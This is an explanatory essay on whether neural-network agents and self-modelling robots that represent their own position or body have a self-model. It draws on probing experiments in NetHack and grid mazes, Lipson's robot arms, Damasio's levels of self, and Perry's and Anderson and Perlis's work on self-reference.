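# Whether an agent that tracks its own state has a model of itself

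## Reading an agent's state from its activations, and what a self-model could mean

In AI research, a self-model is a system's internal representation of itself. Researchers disagree about what such a representation has to contain, and one kind of experiment brings out this disagreement. A team trains a neural network to play a computer game, then trains a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict where the player's character is on the map using only the numbers inside the network. The probe often succeeds. Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Probing for consciousness in machines*, got this result with the dungeon game NetHack and concluded that the network had formed rudimentary models of the world and of itself.

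The network in such a case does contain information about where the character is. Whether it therefore has a model of itself depends on what else a self-model must include, and people who use the term have set quite different requirements.

### Agents, policies and training

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game, one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, perhaps an image of the screen or a list of nearby objects, and produces an action. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a calculation with thousands or billions of adjustable settings called weights. The network takes the observation as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these numbers in several layers, and outputs a score for each available action. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.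 After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every observation.

One observation is often too little to act on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze with a view only of what lies in front of it. The same image of a door could come from many places in the maze, and each place may call for a different move. Many agents therefore carry a memory state, a set of activations that passes from one step to the next. In Murphy's notation, the memory state z changes according to

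z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}),

where a_t is the action the agent has just taken, o_{t+1} is the observation that follows, and SU is the state-update function. The policy π then picks the next action from the new memory state: a_{t+1} = π(z_{t+1}).

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many episodes, each ending in success, failure or a timeout, and a number called the reward scores how it did. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The weights change on a slower time scale than the agent's moves. The memory state typically resets each episode, so what carries over from one episode to the next is in the weights.

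### The maze and the key

A convenient example is the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a small grid game in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green goal square. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick something up, or operate the door. It receives a view of 7 by 7 tiles, with three numbers per tile for the object, its colour and its state (a door can be open, closed or locked). It also receives the compass direction it faces and a line of text stating the task. Success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and failure earns 0. An agent that succeeds in 20 of the 100 allowed steps earns 0.82.

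Suppose an agent has trained on a maze version of this game, with junctions and dead ends but the same key, view and reward. According to *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the agent always occupies the middle cell of the bottom row of its view, and that cell encodes any object it is carrying. Each observation therefore shows whether the agent holds the key, but not its row and column in the maze.

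### How a probe works

To find out whether the maze agent's network contains its position, a researcher lets the trained agent play many episodes. At each step the researcher saves the activations and, from the game software, the true row and column. The probe's job is to get from the activations to the row and column. In its simplest, linear form, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, the probe computes

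ŷ = g(Wh + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g turns the raw result into a prediction ŷ. Training adjusts W and b until the predictions fit the saved examples as well as they can. The agent's network does not change at all. The researcher then scores the probe on examples it did not train on, since a probe with enough weights could simply memorise the ones it did.

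*CORA* (2026) ran trained agents in 1,000 copies of a grid game in which the target object was either a ball or a key, and kept the final memory state from each run. For one type of agent, that state was a list of 571 numbers. The study trained a linear probe to identify the target from these numbers, using 80 percent of the runs, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. The probe had two weights per number, one for each possible answer. The target was a ball in 516 runs and a key in 484, so a probe that ignored the memory state and always answered "ball" would be right about 52 percent of the time. The trained probe's score is meaningful only when compared with that baseline.

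The accuracy a probe has to beat differs from case to case. In a maze with 25 open squares, a random guess at the agent's position is right 4 percent of the time. But if the agent spends a fifth of its steps on the square in front of the door, always naming that square is right 20 percent of the time, so the probe has to beat 20 percent. When the fact is a quantity, researchers compare errors. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forage for food and water in an arena of 96 by 96 squares. They used a linear probe on a memory state of 512 numbers to estimate the agent's distance and direction from its past or future positions. They fitted the probe on the first three quarters of each episode, tested it on the last quarter, and compared its error with that of a baseline built from the agent's average displacement.

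Barez and colleagues recommend two further baselines. One is a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on randomly assigned labels. The probe's accuracy on this task reflects its own capacity to fit patterns, so the researcher subtracts it from the accuracy on the real labels. The other is a probe trained on random representations.

Whether a fact counts as decodable also depends on the type of probe. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grid mazes presented as text, and trained probes to identify whether each cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 percent of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer was right 75.7 percent of the time. Calling the layout of those mazes decodable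 or not decodable without naming the probe would therefore be misleading. A fact is decodable when a stated kind of probe can predict it from the activations better than a stated baseline. Showing that the network uses the fact requires separate evidence.

### Three kinds of fact about one agent

All of the following might be true of the maze agent at the same moment:

1. It is at row 2, column 3, and it holds the key.
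2. It tends to turn left at junctions, and it fails in long mazes.
3. It is a neural network that an algorithm trained by reward over many episodes.

Each is a fact about the agent, and a network could represent any one of them without the others.

The agent's position and whether it has the key are self-state variables, which are facts about the agent's body or belongings within its environment. To represent them, the network needs activations that differ from square to square, differ depending on whether the agent has the key, and update as the agent moves. Having the key is easy to represent because the observation already shows it, but position requires memory because the network has to combine a series of views and moves.

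*Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a corridor of seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the beginning and a door at the end. In training, the agent always starts on square 2, goes back for the key and then walks to the door. It never reaches square 3 without the key, so from there on its location shows that it has the key, and the policy can ignore the key itself. If the agent then starts on square 6 without the key, it still tries to go through the door. A probe for "holds the key" could score well on this agent's ordinary runs just by detecting its location.

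The habit of turning left is a fact about the policy, and the agent can have the habit without representing it. The weights only have to produce a left turn whenever a junction comes up. Arghal and colleagues measured facts of this kind by observing behavior. Their agent chose an optimal move 97.3 percent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids, and its accuracy fell from 100 percent on grids without obstacles to 66.6 percent on the densest mazes. These numbers describe the agent well, but they would be just as true if nothing inside the agent represented them.

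The maze agent has a model of its own policy only if something in the network represents how it would act in situations it is not now in, for example that it would go left at a junction three corridors away or run out of time in a maze twice the size. Arghal and colleagues could decode their agent's next move in about 66 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions, but representing a move the agent is about to make is not enough. Value estimates are a harder case. Many training methods fit, alongside the policy, an estimate of the reward still to come if the agent goes on acting as it does. For the maze agent, this estimate would be low in long mazes because the agent fails in them. The estimate reflects the agent's limits, but a low value could mean either that the maze is hard or that the agent is bad at mazes.

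There is also a practical difficulty, because a probe has to learn from examples in which the answer varies. The maze agent's row and column change as it moves, but it "tends to turn left" and is a trained network at every step in the recording. A program that always gave those answers would score 100 percent without looking at the activations, so a probe's perfect score would not show that the activations encode either fact. Probing for a model of the policy requires a question whose answer changes, such as which way the agent would turn at some other junction. This is one reason why probe experiments report much more about an agent's position than about its policy or what kind of system it is.

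To represent that it is a trained network, the maze agent would need some counterpart of the ideas of a network, of training and of an earlier episode, and it is hard to see where it would get them. Its observations consist of tiles, a compass direction and a sentence about a key. It does not observe the reward, which goes to the algorithm that adjusts its weights. If its memory state is reset for each episode, it holds no record of earlier ones. Training has shaped everything the agent does but has given it no information about training. An agent built on a language model is in a different position, because its training data can include some of the many things people have written about language models.

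### World models and self-models

A world model is an internal representation of the environment's state. In a stronger sense, common in reinforcement learning, it also represents how that state changes when the agent acts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) precisely defines the weaker sense and leaves the effects of actions to later work.

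Their definition needs four ingredients, which the maze can supply. The world W is the complete state of the game, with its walls, door, key and agent. An observation function α turns the world into what the network receives; for an agent with memory, that is the whole series of observations so far. The first part of the network, f₁, turns this input into activations. The candidate model M is a simplified picture of the world, here just row, column and whether the agent has the key. The activations contain M as a world model if there are simple functions φ₁, from the world to M, and g, from the activations to M, such that

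φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Running the network partway on the observations and applying g to its activations gives the same row, column and key as reading them directly from the game. The function g is a probe. It has to be simple, for example linear, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute these values itself. In practice the two results need only agree approximately.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model learned only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. The key fails this test in the maze, since one cell of the view already encodes it. Position is a better candidate, though an experimenter should still run the same probe on the raw observations to check. They call a world model emergent only if M cannot be read just as simply from the network's output. The maze agent passes because it outputs moves, not coordinates.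 Some of the foraging agents of Simmons-Edler and colleagues would fail, because the experimenters trained them to output their own position as well, so we would expect to find position inside the network. A world model is causal if it affects what the network does. One way to test this is by intervention, changing the activations directly and seeing whether behaviour changes as expected.

This definition doesn't distinguish the agent from the rest of the world. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose world model is the robot's own state on a floor plan of the living room. The robot is just another item in W. If a second agent moved through the maze, the network might hold a row and column for each agent, and the definition would apply to both in the same way. So the maze agent could satisfy every condition for a world model that includes its own position, and this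 wouldn't settle whether it has a self-model.

The term "self-model" already has several established uses. In robotics it often means a body model, a representation of the robot's shape and movement. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) contrasts that tradition with its own subject, a network that learns to predict what happens when it alters its own internal workings. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025), the self-model is a separate module that monitors the agent's processing and receives no direct input from the world. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term for representations of one's own mental states. An agent's row and column, decoded from its activations, might count as a small piece of a body model, but they don't fit any of the other uses.

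By the most permissive definition, an agent like the one in the maze already has a rudimentary self-model if its network has decodable self-state variables. A stricter definition requires the representation to be marked as self, meaning that the system treats it as being about the thing whose actions it controls. *Marti-5* (2025) presents an agent designed to pick out a "self" in its sensory input and separate it from the "world". Others hold that a self-model has to cover the agent's own policy and its limits. In AI safety, the question is usually about situational awareness, which commonly means a model's knowledge that it is a model, that people trained it, and that they may be testing it or have deployed it.

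## The view that decoded body state is already a simple self-model

People who call a decoded position or health score a self-model usually think that selves come in layers or degrees, and that the bottom layer is a representation of the state of one's own body. On this view, an agent whose activations contain such a representation has only the beginnings of a self. Immertreu and colleagues took this idea from a theory of human consciousness and looked for the bottom layer in game-playing agents. The roboticist Hod Lipson and his laboratory at Columbia University came to a similar view by building machines that learn the shape of their own bodies.

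### Damasio's levels of self

The theory comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who distinguishes three levels. The protoself is the brain's unconscious representation of the state of the body. Core consciousness arises when the brain represents an object together with the change the object caused in the protoself. This produces a core self, a passing sense that the perception belongs to oneself. Extended consciousness adds memory, language and planning, and with them an autobiographical self that has a past and makes plans.

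Damasio uses "emotion" to mean an unconscious reaction to a stimulus, and "feeling" to mean the brain's representation of that reaction. All the levels serve homeostasis, the process of keeping the body's internal state within survivable limits.

Krauss and Maier, who also worked on the NetHack study, had already applied this scheme to machines in *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* (2020), where they argued that machine learning has taken many of the steps towards core consciousness. In the later NetHack study, Immertreu and colleagues treat any change that a stimulus causes in an agent's body as an emotion. For a robot, this could be a change in battery level or in the angle of a joint. A game character has a simulated body, so a change in its hit points (its remaining health) would count. Suppose a monster's blow lowers the character's hit points from 14 to 9. The blow is the stimulus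 and the drop in hit points is the emotion. Activations that track the drop would be the feeling, and they would belong to a simple protoself.

Immertreu and colleagues define a world model as something that turns perceptions of the outside into an internal representation of whatever structure and dynamics matter to the agent. A self-model does the same with perceptions of the agent's internal state. On their account, core consciousness would need both, plus a model of how each affects the other. Their self-model represents the agent's body, not its policy or training. They say they are looking for precursors of consciousness and do not claim that their agents experience anything.

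A self-model defined this way doesn't require a concept of oneself. A creature with only a protoself has no such concept, yet Damasio counts the protoself as the first level of self. I think this is the best argument for the inclusive view. If the more elaborate kinds of self develop from a map of the body, it is reasonable to call that map a rudimentary self-model, much as one might call a patch of light-sensitive cells a rudimentary eye.

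Position fits the scheme less well than hit points do, because a row and column relate the body to a room rather than describing the body alone, as a joint angle does. Immertreu and colleagues suggest that an agent's ability to tell where it is may point to basic core consciousness. They call this inconclusive, and they went on to measure position.

### The three NetHack experiments

The agents trained in MiniHack, a tool for building small scenarios inside NetHack. Each scenario was a room of 15 by 15 squares with a staircase at a random start and another at a random goal. The "random" room contained nothing else. The "monster" room added three monsters, and the "trap" room added 15 invisible traps that teleport the agent to a random free square. The "ultimate" room had both monsters and traps and was dark, so the agent could see only the squares next to it. The agent earned 1 point for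 reaching the goal and lost 0.001 points for each step, and an episode lasted at most 300 steps. The training algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method that limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The researchers then let each trained agent play and recorded 230,000 samples of its activations and true position. They trained probes on 200,000 of these and tested them on the other 30,000. The probes scored every possible value of the x and y coordinates separately, and the highest-scoring value for each coordinate was the answer. With 15 possible values per coordinate, a random guess is right 6.7 percent of the time.

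In the first experiment the agent had no memory. It saw the whole map and a close-up of 9 by 9 squares centred on itself. The researchers fitted linear probes to seven layers of its network.

In the second experiment, the agent no longer had the map and saw only a 5 by 5 area of squares. To compensate, the researchers gave it an LSTM (long short-term memory) cell, a component that passes two lists of 512 numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, from each step to the next. They fitted linear and three-layer probes to both lists. They discarded every sample from the two outermost rows and columns on each side, where a visible wall would have revealed the agent's position. That left 11 possible values per coordinate and raised chance accuracy to 9.1 percent.

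The third experiment shrank the view to 3 by 3 squares. Discarding one row or column on each side was enough here, so chance was 7.7 percent. The table gives each agent's lowest and highest mean accuracy, in percent, across the layers or probe types.

| What the agent saw | Random | Monster | Trap | Ultimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map and 9 × 9 view, no memory | – | – | 8.0–8.8 | 25.2–35.1 | 6.7 |
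| 5 × 5 view, with memory | 25.6–37.4 | 58.5–67.4 | 40.6–47.3 | 25.1–30.4 | 9.1 |
| 3 × 3 view, with memory | 54.8–59.7 | 49.5–54.7 | 34.0–36.3 | 27.6–30.4 | 7.7 |

The best per-coordinate accuracy, 67.4 percent, came from a three-layer probe on the cell state of the monster-room agent. If the errors in x and y were independent, the probe would identify the right square about 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for a random guess among 121 squares.

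The second and third experiments are the ones that support the inclusive view. In the middle of the room, the agent's current observation isn't enough to determine its position, so the information has to come from memory. The agents also developed this record of their position without being trained to output their coordinates. They earned points for reaching a staircase.

The first experiment is harder to interpret. Immertreu and colleagues note that its probe scores might reflect direct observation, since the map shows the agent's location. But the agent's location was also visible in the trap room, where the probes scored only 8.8 percent, barely above chance.

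### Are the baselines and the variable the right ones?

As in the maze, an even guess may be too low a baseline, because the agent's walks don't cover the room evenly. An agent that goes directly from one random square to another crosses the middle more often than the edges. By a rough calculation, always naming the middle column would then be right 10 or 11 percent of the time in the second experiment, instead of 9.1 percent. This correction is small, but it could be much larger for an agent that searches along a habitual route or gets stuck in a corner for most of its 300 steps.

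The agents' movement habits may affect the scores. In the plain room, the top score was 37.4 percent for the agent with the 5 by 5 view and 59.7 percent for the agent with the smaller view. Seeing less is unlikely to make an agent better at tracking its position, so the two agents probably moved differently and one was easier to predict. Immertreu and colleagues propose comparing all the agents on the same plain map. They report small spreads over ten runs, but each run retrains the probe on the same activations, so the spreads don't measure how much the score would differ for another agent trained the same way.

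They report no test of an untrained network, which is close to one of the baselines that Barez and colleagues recommend. The omission matters for agents with memory, because even an untrained LSTM cell mixes earlier observations into its current state. If the agent saw a wall three steps ago, a probe might find traces of it in that state and get some information about position, even though the network had learned nothing. I doubt that skewed routes and leftover traces explain all of a score like 67.4 percent. But without the two comparisons, we can't say how much of it is due to training.

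A more basic problem for the self-model claim is that these agents never received hit points, the natural example of body state, as input. The researchers had removed the part of the network that reads NetHack's status line, where hit points appear. The reward didn't track the character's health directly either, because it depended on the staircase and the number of steps.

Work on bodily feeling gives some reason to treat an agent's position as a fact about the world rather than about its internal state. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* separates feelings such as hunger and thirst, which describe the body's internal state, from perceptions of the external world and of one's own movements. A row and column are much more like these perceptions than like hunger or thirst. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* treats feelings of the body's internal state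 as the events with which consciousness begins.

When outlining their method, Immertreu and colleagues infer from a successful position probe that the agent has a world model. In their summary, they infer both a world model and a self-model from the same probes. Their discussion describes the difference between the two as crucial but leaves it to future research, which might give agents internal variables such as hit points and reward them for changes in these. They also leave interventions on the position code for later. The experiments therefore provide decent evidence that some of these networks encode position, but no separate evidence for a model of the self.

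Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, study a variable closer to Damasio's kind. Their gridworld agents estimate how much "pain" they are in using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring a hidden state from a series of observations. The estimate then feeds into the reward. Petrowski and Gašić call this self-awareness and report that agents with it significantly outperformed standard ones. The internal state affects learning because the experimenters built it to do so, whereas the position code in the NetHack agents arose without anyone designing it.

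### Robots that learn their own bodies

Body models in robotics do more than record the body's current state. An early one came from Lipson's group in 2006, for a robot with four hinged legs. *‘Consciousness’ in robots was once taboo. Now it’s the last word*, in The San Juan Daily Star, describes how the robot moved about, recorded how its sensor readings changed, and built a stick-figure simulation of itself. It then worked out a way to move forward in the simulation and used that method on a real table. When the researchers removed a leg, Scientific American reports, the robot's self-image changed over time and it learned to move without the leg. The programmers had given the robot some laws of physics in advance.

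In Quanta Magazine's *Curious About Consciousness?* (2019), Lipson describes a robot arm, presented by his group that year, that made 1,000 random movements over some 30 hours while recording where its tip went, and learned a model from the data. The model also made damage easy to notice. A healthy arm came within about 4 centimetres of its target, so a miss of 16 centimetres meant that something had changed. After the researchers fitted a deformed part, the arm needed only about 10 percent as much data as it had first collected to correct its model.

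Both of these models covered only part of the body. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues set out to model all of it in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021; published in *Science Robotics* in 2022). Their network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and outputs how far the point would be from the robot's surface with the joints at those angles. Five depth cameras recorded the training data as the arm moved at random.

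To touch a ball, a program adjusts the joint angles in the model until the distance to the ball is almost zero, and then the arm moves. The same model can check a planned movement for collisions. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle, the planner found 95 routes that the model predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

In one damage test, Chen and colleagues unplugged a motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. The program compared the arm's actual shape with the model's prediction and found a large difference. It then searched for the joint angles that would best explain the new shape. One joint always came out near 90 degrees, whatever the command had been, which identified the broken motor. In another test, the researchers attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm. All the joint angles matched the commands, so the program attributed the difference to a change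 in the shape of the body itself. After about 50 new examples and eight minutes of further training, the model matched the arm again.

Hu, Lin and Lipson did this with a single ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The camera photographed a four-jointed arm as it moved through its range in steps of 9 degrees. This produced 12,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels, each paired with the arm's joint angles. A colour filter turned each image into a silhouette of the arm.

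The network never receives a three-dimensional shape to copy. For a point X in space and joint angles A₀ to A₃, it computes

(σ, α) = P(C(X′), K(A₂, A₃)),

where σ is the density, meaning whether the arm occupies the point, and α is whether the camera can see it there. C and K are small networks that process the point and the last two joint angles, and P combines their outputs. X′ is the same point after undoing the rotation of the first two joints. Turning the arm's base in front of a fixed camera is equivalent to moving the camera around a fixed base, and the researchers built this piece of geometry in. To predict one pixel, the system adds up σ × α at 64 points along the line of sight. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted picture and the real silhouette, and a three-dimensional body model forms because it is what makes the pictures come out right.

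Hu and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 images it hadn't trained on. One baseline picked a training image at random, and the other picked the training image with the most similar joint angles. The model had a lower error than both, for two arms and for a version that modelled only the tip of one arm. Beating the second baseline is more telling, because a system that had only memorised its training poses could do no better than look up the nearest one.

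The arm could then follow a spiral through the air and find its way around obstacles whose positions the researchers had given it. When they swapped in a bent link, the model's predicted images stopped matching the camera's, and further training on images of the bent arm reduced the error. The evaluation was limited because the researchers had no direct measurement of the real arm in three dimensions and scored predictions only as flat images.

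### What a body model has that a coordinate lacks

In these robots, the current joint angles are an input that comes straight from sensors in the motors, so nobody needs a probe to find them. The model learns what follows from those angles, including angles the arm has never had. It can predict whether the elbow would hit a box if the shoulder turned 40 degrees, and the prediction doesn't depend on where the arm is now.

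A decoded coordinate gives only the agent's current position. The NetHack agents' networks may also have contained something that predicted where a different move would take the agent, but the probes didn't test for it. Tracking a position differs from predicting the result of a move much as the weaker sense of "world model" differs from the stronger one. Some of the group's work goes further toward prediction. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a model that takes motor commands and video from the robot's own viewpoint and predicts the robot's future states.

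Errors in a body model can also matter to the robot. If the arm bends, the model's prediction fails, and the rest of the system can use that failure as a signal. When a probe misreads an agent's position, only the researcher notices. The robot's planner also certainly uses the body model, because engineers wrote it to do so, whereas it is still an open question whether the NetHack agents use the information that probes decode.

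The robot arm is therefore a much better example for the inclusive view than the game. The example is still limited, because engineers wrote the planning and damage-detection procedures that use the arm's learned model of its body.

### The argument from degrees

Lipson goes beyond the claim that the arm has a body model and calls this a form of self-awareness. He argues in the Quanta Magazine interview that a system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree, and that the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. He treats where one's hand is about to move and why one exists as the same kind of question with different time horizons. He grants that philosophers may reject this definition, but it lets one measure self-awareness by comparing the system's simulation of itself with the model an engineer would write by hand.

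In USC Viterbi's *Teaching Robots Self-Awareness of their Own Bodies*, a roboticist named Berry similarly says that every definition of self-awareness allows for a spectrum, and that a body representation differs from profound thought in degree.

Lipson has described the 2022 arm in different ways. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), he called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", but added that it was trivial compared with that of humans. He told Rao (2022), in *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body*, that the work was a first step towards sentient robotics. Parshall, in *This experimental robot replicates a distinctly human sense*, reports him as saying that the arm isn't self-aware in the human or even the animal sense.

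The press coverage included sceptics. Baum (2022), in *MIRROR, MIRROR Scientists built a ‘self-aware’ robot that can PERCEIVE itself*, repeats an academic's verdict in *New Scientist* that the method might lead to useful applications, "but not self-awareness". The blogger Paul Mealing (2022), in *AI and sentience*, compares the arm to a phone that reports its GPS coordinates. He also doesn't think proprioception, people's sense of where their limbs are, contributes to self-awareness, because it works subconsciously.

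The phone comparison seems to me about right for the NetHack agents, but it understates the arm's model. A phone has its coordinates, but it can't work out whether it would fit through a gap if turned sideways, which is the sort of thing the arm's model is for. The point about proprioception is stronger, but it challenges the word "awareness", not the body model. Damasio's protoself is unconscious too, and Immertreu and colleagues could accept everything Mealing says about proprioception without giving up their claim.

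Lipson defines self-awareness as the ability to simulate oneself, with the degree set by the quality of the simulation. Under this definition, it makes no difference whether a robot learned its model or an engineer supplied it. Rao mentions Shakey, a robot from around the time of the Apollo moon landings, whose engineers had given it a model of itself. Shakey would therefore have been somewhat self-aware, a consequence that may bother people more. A defender of the inclusive view can accept it, but it is far from what most readers of those headlines would have understood.

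The scale also doesn't cover everything its defenders want to place on it. A coordinate doesn't simulate anything, so the position code in the NetHack agents would score zero on Lipson's measure unless there is a predictive model behind it. At the upper end, a perfect simulation of an arm would still not show how the robot chooses its actions. Lipson's group treats that as separate work. In one project, according to Scientific American, a second controller modelled the first one's behaviour. Lipson expects the modelling of bodies and the modelling of minds to converge, and he told Quanta Magazine that believing this will lead to human-level cognition is "completely a leap of faith".

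Damasio's theory may require more than either kind of system has. According to *The self and conscious experience*, Damasio holds that the protoself generates basic bodily feelings, and that these make it possible to distinguish self from non-self. The robot arm never had to make that distinction. Its makers painted it black and blue, put it in front of a plain background and filtered out everything else, so the only body in the training images was its own. In the NetHack rooms, the agent was always at the centre of its view. A robot that shares a room with other moving bodies has to work out which body it controls. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) addresses this problem.

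## Whether the agent must represent itself as itself

An agent can represent something that is in fact itself without representing it as itself. People do this when they fail to recognise their own voice on a recording. Some philosophers hold that a self-representation must be marked as being about the self. Others reply that an agent with only one body to track doesn't need the mark. The maze agent's row and column are a good case for comparing these views, because they are certainly facts about the agent, but it is unclear whether anything in its network marks them as facts about the agent.

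### The shopper with the torn sack

*Self-Consciousness in Cognitive Systems* (Beckermann, 2003) quotes the story that opens a 1979 paper by the philosopher John Perry. Perry saw a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor and pushed his cart around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each trip. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

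Perry's belief about the shopper with the torn sack was true, and it was about himself, but it led him to look for somebody else. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, add a variation. Suppose Perry is the only bearded philosopher in the market, and he learns that the only bearded philosopher in the market is making the mess. This belief concerns the same man and the same mess as "I am making the mess", but it might only make him search harder for a bearded man. To check his own cart, he must also believe that he himself is the bearded philosopher.

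Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. Perry called the "I" in his story the essential indexical. No description can replace it, however detailed, because he could always fail to realise that the description fits him. Readers often took him to mean that nobody can have such thoughts without an indexical. Anderson and Perlis note that Perry later clarified that indexicals seemed essential for expressing the thoughts, not for having them.

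The story also raises a puzzle about how people learn about themselves. To get from "the bearded philosopher is making a mess" to "I am making a mess", Perry needs the belief "I am the bearded philosopher", which is already a belief about himself as himself. It seems he must have some grasp of himself before he can learn any such fact. Anderson and Perlis call this grasp the essential prehension, and they try to demystify it by working out how an engineer would build it into a robot.

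### The robot that leaks oil

Their imaginary robot, JP-B4, has a knowledge base, a list of statements that its control program consults and that serve as its beliefs. JP-B4 is leaking oil. It sees the oil on the floor and records that some robot is leaking. It now has to work out that it is the leaking robot and get itself, rather than its colleague KQ-C5, to the repair shop.

Anderson and Perlis first consider a robot with two rules. The first is that anything leaking oil needs repair. The second is that the robot must find, grab and tow to the shop anything that needs repair and isn't already there. Suppose the entry `leaking_oil(I)` appears in the robot's knowledge base. If the word "I" were what mattered in Perry's story, this entry should send the robot to the shop. Instead the robot tries to find, grab and tow something named "I", and most likely reports that it can't find it. The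 word "I" is therefore not sufficient to make the robot take itself in for repair.

They then change the procedure so that the robot drives to the shop if the name it receives is "JP-B4". For any other name, it finds, grabs and tows as before. They also give the robot a language program that follows the ordinary rules for "I". When the robot reports the entry `leaking_oil(JP-B4)`, it says "I am leaking oil", and when it hears someone else say "I am tired", it records that the speaker is tired. The word "I" is therefore not necessary either, since this robot gets itself repaired and talks about it correctly without having "I" anywhere in its knowledge base.

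The entry that moves the robot is the one containing "JP-B4", and it does so because of how the designers connected that name to the controls. They could have used "I" for the same job, or any other string of characters. Anderson and Perlis generalise this into a definition. A token, meaning a symbol inside the system, is a self-representation for JP-B4 just in case:

1. JP-B4 represents with the token.
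2. The token is a representation of JP-B4.
3. Whenever JP-B4 acts on something under a description that has the token as its direct object, the action is in fact directed at JP-B4.

The last condition excludes "the only bearded philosopher in the market". Perry can use that phrase to think about a man who is in fact Perry, but an intention to stop the only bearded philosopher wouldn't make him stop. Anderson and Perlis mention a real case of the same kind, which a rehabilitation centre reported to them. When patients with certain kinds of brain damage were told to put cream on their faces, they applied it to the image in the mirror.

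The definition doesn't depend on how much the system knows. JP-B4 might have more detailed information about KQ-C5 than about itself, but "KQ-C5" would still not be a self-representation for it.

### How a sensor can file facts under the right name

The robot still has to record the leak in its knowledge base under the name "JP-B4". If it looked down and saw oil running along a torso, it would already need to know whose torso it was. Anderson and Perlis solve this through the design of the sensors. A satellite positioning receiver on JP-B4 measures only JP-B4's location, so the designers can format each reading as `at_location(JP-B4, x, y)`. Likewise, a sensor in the robot's elbow measures only that elbow. The robot doesn't have to work out whose state these readings describe, because it is always JP-B4's.

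A camera is harder to deal with because it picks up many objects. But if the robot measures all positions from itself, it is always at the origin of its own coordinates, so it can follow a simple rule and file whatever it perceives about the object at the origin under "JP-B4". If the camera can move, the robot must also know how the camera is positioned relative to its body for the rule to work. The joint sensors supply this, and the robot can also use them to locate its limbs in the space it sees. If it sees oil coming from where its elbow is, it can record at once that JP-B4 is leaking.

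On this account, the essential prehension is a set of facts about how information flows through the robot. The robot doesn't judge that a reading is about itself, and it couldn't decide otherwise. Anderson and Perlis compare this to waking up in a laboratory and finding that you control a robot body. Even if you firmly believed that a person couldn't be transplanted into a robot, you would still take that body to be the one you now inhabit.

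In the robot arms built at Columbia University, the joint sensors also measure only the arm itself, and the planning program sends its commands to that same arm, so an action planned for the modelled body is carried out by the robot's own body. The body model therefore plausibly meets the condition about action, although nothing in the system needs to use the model to distinguish the arm from other arms.

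### What is missing from a decoded coordinate

Suppose a probe finds row 2, column 3 in the maze agent's activations, and further tests show that the agent uses this information to choose its moves. The activations then represent a fact about the agent. In JP-B4's notation, the complete fact would be `at_location(agent, 2, 3)`. The probe has found only the 2 and the 3. It couldn't have found anything that stands for the agent, because every example in its training data was about the same agent.

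The condition about action is awkward to apply to the maze agent, which has no action like towing that it could perform on either itself or another agent. One could say that the agent meets the condition trivially, since it never acts on itself as an object. Or one could read "move forward" as "move this agent forward" and say that it meets the condition because the network's outputs control only one character. Either way, we learn very little from its meeting the condition. JP-B4 needed a special token because it had to treat another robot differently from itself, and the maze has no other robot.

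### Rain in Z-land

Perry also supplied the main argument for leaving the self implicit. In a 1986 paper, he imagined the isolated people of Z-land, who have never been anywhere else. When they say "it is raining", what they say is true if it is raining in Z-land, and they don't need any idea of Z-land to say it. Perry calls Z-land an unarticulated constituent of the report, meaning that the report is about Z-land although no part of it stands for Z-land.

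The residents can talk about the weather without naming the place, because the place never changes. *Self-Concernment without Self-Reference* (de sá Pereira, 2016) describes a version in which anthropologists arrive and hand out mobile phones. Once the residents talk about the weather with people elsewhere, they have to learn to say where it is raining.

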